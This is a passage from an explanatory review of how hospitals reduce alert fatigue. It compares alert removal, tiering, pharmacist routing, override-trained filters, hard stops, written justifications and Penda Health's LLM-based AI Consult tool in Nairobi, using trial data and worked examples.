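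Each factor then splits the clinicians into two groups of about 80, with 320 planted errors in each group. Allowing for some similarity between one clinician's answers, this is enough to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points in the share of errors caught. If the critics of institutions are right, showing clinicians the full chart and making rejection easy should make a large difference. Those changes should have little effect if limited attention is the problem, and only the clinicians who had to commit to an answer first should do much better.

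The researchers would also have to record how long each review took. Suppose clinicians who write down their own answer catch 80% of errors at four minutes per draft, and the others catch 40% at one minute. With one draft in ten wrong, the first group catches 1.2 errors an hour and the second 2.4. A hospital that has to review every draft and can pay for the time should choose the slower method. If it can't pay for the time, it might do better to use the slower method only for drafts where an error could kill someone.

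Loss of skill develops over months, so it needs a separate trial. Endoscopy centers that plan to buy an AI system could draw lots for who gets it first, and every center could do a random share of its colonoscopies without AI throughout the trial. If detection without AI falls at the centers that have the system and holds steady at those still waiting, neither the season nor a general rise in workload can explain the fall. Switching the AI off for two weeks at the end would help show whether the doctors had lost a skill or picked up a habit, since a habit should fade much sooner than a lost skill returns.

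## Which changes make clinicians act on the alerts that matter?

Hospitals can change their alerts more easily than they can change how much attention clinicians pay to them. They can delete poor alerts, make warnings of serious danger look different, send some alerts to a pharmacist, or have a model hide those a doctor would probably dismiss. They can also block the order or require a written reason for overriding the alert. This works on doctors who have stopped reading alerts, but it also delays doctors whose orders are correct.

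### Removing alerts

In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center had 419 rule-based alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted them 1.5% of the time. McCoy, Russo and colleagues describe the center's Clickbusters program in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*. Volunteers each took on an alert, checked how often it appeared and who dismissed it, consulted the people who saw it most, reviewed the medical evidence, and proposed changing or deleting the alert. They earned points based on how burdensome and complex the alert was, and the winners received a "golden mouse" trophy.

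In two rounds of about three months, 24 volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. They left 32 alone, changed 42 and switched off ten, which cut the weekly total of alerts by about 71,000, or 15%. A single alert about chronic care management accounted for 40,813 of these, and a primary care doctor with no certificate in building alerts removed it. Some changes were less drastic, such as replacing a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a mark beside the reading.

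The organizers spent about 120 hours on preparation, and volunteers each spent between two and more than 20 hours. If the volunteers averaged ten hours, the program took 360 hours in total. If each deleted alert would have taken someone one second, the deletions saved that much time in 18 weeks. The saving may have been smaller, because more than 90% of the hospital's alerts did not interrupt anyone.

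McCoy and colleagues don't report whether clinicians paid more attention to the remaining alerts. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore did look into this. In January 2014, it switched off all drug interaction alerts rated "intermediate" and kept only the "severe" ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after, for orders that set off a single alert:

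| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted | Alerts after | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but the number accepted fell from 398 to 175. Deleting the alerts that doctors accept least will raise the rate even if nobody reads more carefully. The researchers couldn't separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period, and they concede that acceptance of severe alerts may not have changed. The duplicate and allergy alerts are a better test because the hospital didn't change their rules, and doctors accepted no more of them than before.

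This suggests that removing unhelpful alerts may not restore clinicians' attention. But five months may be too short to undo a years-old habit, and the remaining pop-ups looked the same as the old ones, with the severity hidden behind a "Details" button. The hospital may also have removed too few alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports that the optimal number is unknown.

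### Making severe alerts look different

Tiering means displaying alerts differently according to their severity, so that a doctor can recognize a dangerous interaction without reading the text. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service, only one of which tiered its alerts. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29% at the hospital with tiered alerts and 10% at the other.

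For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100% at the tiered hospital and 34% at the other. The tiered hospital had made those alerts hard stops, so the 100% doesn't show that doctors were paying attention. The moderately severe alerts are more informative, and compliance with them was also higher at the tiered hospital, at 29% compared with 10%. But the two hospitals had different doctors and patients, and nobody measured compliance at the tiered hospital before it introduced tiers.

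Tiering also depends on the severity ratings, which interaction tables assign to pairs of drugs without accounting for the individual patient. A "moderate" interaction may be serious for someone with failing kidneys. If doctors learn from the tiers to skip moderate alerts, they will skip that one too.

### Sending alerts to a pharmacist

A hospital can send some alerts to a pharmacist, who reads the chart and contacts the doctor only if the problem is real. In a 2019 review of medication alerts, Hussain and colleagues compared the usual pop-up for prescribers with several alternatives, including tiering. Only tailoring alerts to clinicians' roles, for example by sending some to pharmacists, appeared to increase prescribers' acceptance. The studies measured acceptance too differently for the reviewers to combine their results, so this finding is tentative.

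Suppose a pharmacist screens 200 interaction alerts a day before they reach doctors, and ten of them call for action. At a minute per alert, the screening takes three hours and 20 minutes. If the pharmacist recognizes eight of the ten and passes on four others by mistake, doctors get 12 messages a day, two thirds of which call for action, instead of 200 alerts, of which 5% do. Doctors may also find a colleague harder to dismiss than a pop-up.

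But the 200 alerts still exist, and the pharmacist who reads them now gets the false alarms. UCSF's overloaded pharmacist closed the overdose warning just as the doctor had. Routing alerts to a pharmacist helps if the hospital pays for the pharmacist's time. Otherwise it moves the fatigue to another person. Alerts that call a rapid response team directly, such as the deterioration alerts in New Jersey, are also a form of routing and need the same staffing.

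### Filters that learn from overrides

A machine-learning filter predicts which alerts a clinician would probably override and hides them. To build one, programmers collect past alerts with facts about each, such as the drug, the patient's laboratory results and the doctor's specialty. They also need a label for each alert, which is the answer the model learns to predict. They can use whether the clinician overrode the alert, since the electronic record already contains this. The hospital then chooses a cutoff, for example hiding any alert with a predicted chance of override above 98%.

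An override doesn't show whether the doctor was right to dismiss the alert. Suppose 10% of alerts are correct. If doctors override 98% of the wrong alerts and 60% of the correct ones, about 6% of overridden alerts are correct, so an override is some evidence that the alert was wrong. If doctors override 98% of both kinds, 10% of overridden alerts are correct, the same as for alerts in general, so overrides give no information about which alerts to hide.

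The Alabama prescribers came close to the second case, since they overrode nearly every allergy alert regardless of the recorded reaction. A filter trained on their clicks would learn to hide warnings of anaphylaxis. It could also learn which doctors override alerts rather than which alerts are unimportant. If rushed doctors override the most, the filter will hide the most alerts from them, though they may be the most likely to make a mistake. Clinicians can't respond to an alert they never see, so the filter gets no evidence that hiding it was wrong.

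Hospitals can reduce these dangers by showing a random few percent of the alerts the filter would otherwise hide, and by training the filter on expert reviewers' verdicts instead of clicks. At ten minutes a chart, 5,000 verdicts would take more than 800 hours.

Researchers at Vanderbilt used the same data more cautiously. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, they trained a model on clinicians' responses and had it propose readable changes to the alert rules instead of hiding alerts. Experts decided which changes made sense, and the researchers estimated that the approved ones would eliminate 9.3% of alerts. Some of the proposals, based on data from 2019, matched changes that the hospital's reviewers had since made by hand, which suggests that the model had found real faults in the rules as well as clinicians' habits. The expert check prevents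 the model from turning a bad habit directly into a rule, though experts who share the habit might approve it.

The comments that clinicians type when they override an alert can include details that a click doesn't record, such as that the alert came too early in the visit. *Why do users override alerts?* used a large language model to summarize such comments. This would work poorly where doctors type nonsense, as many did in Riyadh.

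### When hiding half the alerts is a gain

If a hospital has 1,000 alerts a month and 100 are correct, a filter that removes half of all alerts and 2% of the correct ones would leave 500 alerts, 98 of them correct.

| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 500 |
| Correct alerts | 100 | 98 |
| Share correct | 10% | 19.6% |

If clinicians heed a share h of correct alerts without the filter and a share h′ with it, they heed 100h without it and 98h′ with it. They heed more correct alerts with the filter if

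h′ > h / 0.98

If clinicians heed 20% of correct alerts before the change, they only have to heed 20.4% afterward to make up for the two lost warnings. If the quieter screen raises the share to 30%, they heed 29 correct alerts a month instead of 20. But if they already heed 99%, as staff on a small specialist unit might, no gain in attention can make up for the loss, because they would have to heed more than 100% of the remaining correct alerts.

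The Baltimore results suggest that the share might not rise at all. In that case clinicians heed 19.6 correct alerts a month instead of 20, so they lose about five a year and are spared 6,000 interruptions. Only 0.4% of the hidden alerts are correct (two of 500). If heeding a correct alert averts harm worth 500 interruptions, as in the earlier example, each hidden alert was worth

0.004 × 0.2 × 500 = 0.4 interruptions

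and cost one, so hiding it was still right. If the two hidden warnings concern overdoses like the one at UCSF, and averting each is worth 50,000 interruptions, every hidden alert was worth 40. The filter is then a bad bargain despite losing only 2% of the correct alerts. A hospital should therefore ask which correct alerts a filter loses as well as how many, and exempt any class that can warn of a fatal error.

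### Blocking the order

A hard stop doesn't rely on the doctor's attention. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) summarize their team's 2010 randomized trial involving warfarin and Septra, which together can cause bleeding. Pharmacists at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital already phoned doctors who ordered both, but some doctors kept prescribing them together.

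The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 residents and nurse practitioners to keep this arrangement or to get a nearly hard stop. Clinicians in the hard-stop group saw a window stating that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed Septra. To get past it, they had to phone the pharmacy or state that the Septra was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

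Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 hard stops, compared with 13.5% of alerts in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. This difference overstates the advantage of hard stops over a pharmacist's phone call, since the pharmacist might well call after the ten minutes were up. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, so even hard stops may become less effective with repetition.

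The university's ethics board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from half of the clinicians. It later ended the trial early because the alert had delayed or prevented treatment for four patients. Two waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. A third waited three days for Septra, and a fourth, who was critically ill, did not get the Septra they needed to prevent infection. The researchers found no clots or infections caused by the delays.

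The trial can't show whether the hard stop did more good than harm, because nobody had checked how many patients on both drugs bled. The alerts in the hard-stop group involved 52 patients. If the percentages for alerts also hold for patients, the stop kept about 23 more of them off the combination. If one in 20 of those would have bled seriously (an invented figure), the stop prevented about one serious bleed and delayed or blocked four treatments, and doctors could reasonably disagree about whether that was worthwhile.

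Hard stops make more sense for orders that are wrong for every patient. No patient needs 38½ Septra tablets at once, so blocking that order would not have delayed a dose anyone needed. But many patients need an antibiotic that interacts with their blood thinner, and the danger of a hard stop for them depends on how quickly someone at the pharmacy answers the phone.

### Reasons that colleagues can read

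In a randomized trial published in 2016, Meeker and colleagues tested three ways to stop primary care clinicians from prescribing antibiotics for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. In the first, the software prompted any clinician who ordered such a prescription to type a justification, which colleagues could then read in the patient's record. In the second, clinicians received emails comparing their rate of unnecessary prescriptions with that of the top performers. The third suggested alternative treatments.

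Unnecessary prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% with the written justification and from 19.9% to 3.7% with the emails, according to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, perhaps because those clinicians knew that researchers were watching. The drop was about seven percentage points larger with the justification than in the control group, and about five points larger with the emails.

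If this prompt worked better than the comment box in Riyadh, the most likely reason is that colleagues could read what clinicians wrote, and few people want a colleague to find gibberish as their reason for an antibiotic. The prompt also concerned prescriptions that are almost never right, so clinicians had little cause to think it was a false alarm. Requiring a written reason at every allergy alert would probably produce the same result as in Riyadh, even if colleagues could read the reasons.

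The effect of the justification didn't last. A year after the trial ended, unnecessary prescribing had risen again, and only the clinicians who had received the comparisons were still doing less of it than the control group, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. This may be because clinicians can remember how they rank, while a prompt works only when it is on the screen. The trial measured prescribing and used return visits for possible bacterial infections as a safety check, so it wasn't designed to show that patients got better.

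### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, and often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda's AI Consult tool checks their notes during the visit and flags possible mistakes. It uses a general language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o) with written instructions and examples, so it doesn't learn from clinicians' overrides.

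In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of them. The advice was actively harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those the harmful recommendation ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient that was absent from the final notes. Penda's own audit of 100 early cases found no unsafe advice. That would be very unlikely by chance if the true rate of harmful advice was 7.8%, so the two sets of reviewers probably used different standards.

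Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version, which runs by itself. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model checks everything written so far and returns a color:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a checkmark.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore.
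- Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

A red alert is therefore a soft stop. Penda spent months adjusting what counted as red. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert, but an incomplete history usually didn't, because early versions required far more detail than clinicians there normally record. Timing also mattered, because when the check ran only as the patient left for the pharmacy, clinicians had already explained the treatment and found it awkward to take back.

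From January 30 to April 18, 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics had AI Consult. For the others, the software recorded the alerts without showing them. Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", where the model's last check of some part of the visit was still red. At first this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the red pop-ups made almost no difference.

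In March, Penda began coaching its clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and leaders discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Penda told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits with a red result at the first check dropped from 45% to 35%. But the 10% of clinicians who ignored the most alerts started ignoring more of them again towards the end.

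Coaching may not explain all of the improvement. During the first month, the pop-ups were slow and didn't always appear, and engineers fixed this at about the time the coaching started.

To measure errors, 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. In the month before coaching, they had made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could be due to chance.

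These results have weaknesses. Two physicians who graded the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The physicians also saw only the record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits that ended with a green checkmark for diagnosis, compared with 46.2% of those left in red.

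The median visit took 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0, which adds more than an hour a day for a clinician who sees 20 patients. Patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of those treated without it said they weren't feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer.

Two patients died in cases that Penda reviewed. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician didn't have the tool, so nobody could see the several red alerts the software had raised. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool. The model recommended giving oxygen, but this was in the first month, and Penda couldn't establish whether the alerts had appeared on the screen.

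### The randomized trial that followed

A separate trial began at the 16 clinics four days after that study ended. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis.

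Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The true effect could be anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it rules out a very large benefit but not a modest one.

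Experts again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better. They also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered only 28.4% of these responses justified, which suggests that clinicians often do less than they should even when most alerts are right.

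The benefit may have been hard to see partly because the trial offered no incentives to use the tool, whereas the 2025 study had coaches and rankings. Another possible reason is that many control clinicians had just spent 11 weeks using AI Consult and learned from it, if Penda formed new groups for the trial. The tool cost only about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient.

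A two-week follow-up can also miss the most important outcomes. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says that on any other day the child "would have just gone home". If the child had gone home, the trial might well have counted the visit as a success, because a child with an undetected heart defect can seem fine for two weeks. Nobody can tell from one story how often this happens, or whether another clinician would have heard the same sound unaided.

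### What has worked, and for whom

| Remedy | Effect on clinicians | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Removing alerts | Fewer alerts, but no more attention to other types in Baltimore | Not measured |
| Tiering | Higher compliance at one hospital than at another | Not measured |
| Sending alerts to pharmacists | Probably higher acceptance | Not established |
| Filters trained on overrides | Estimated from past data only | Untested |
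| Hard stop | Large change in a randomized trial, fading over time | Four treatments delayed or missed, benefit unknown |
| Visible justification | Fewer unnecessary antibiotics in a randomized trial, but only while it lasted | Not shown |
| AI Consult | Better-rated decisions in two randomized comparisons | No clear difference |

The remedies with the best evidence of changing behavior all make ignoring an alert inconvenient or embarrassing. Removing or filtering alerts is easier on clinicians and saves them time, which is reason enough to delete a useless alert even if clinicians don't read the remaining ones more carefully. None of these remedies has yet been shown to make patients healthier.

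Coaching is probably the most valuable thing to test next. The share of visits left in red halved at Penda while coaches were working there, but no trial has separated their effect from that of the repaired software. Penda could measure the effect of coaching by giving it to a random half of the clinicians who already have the tool. It would also have to check that clinicians don't start following incorrect red alerts to protect their rankings.
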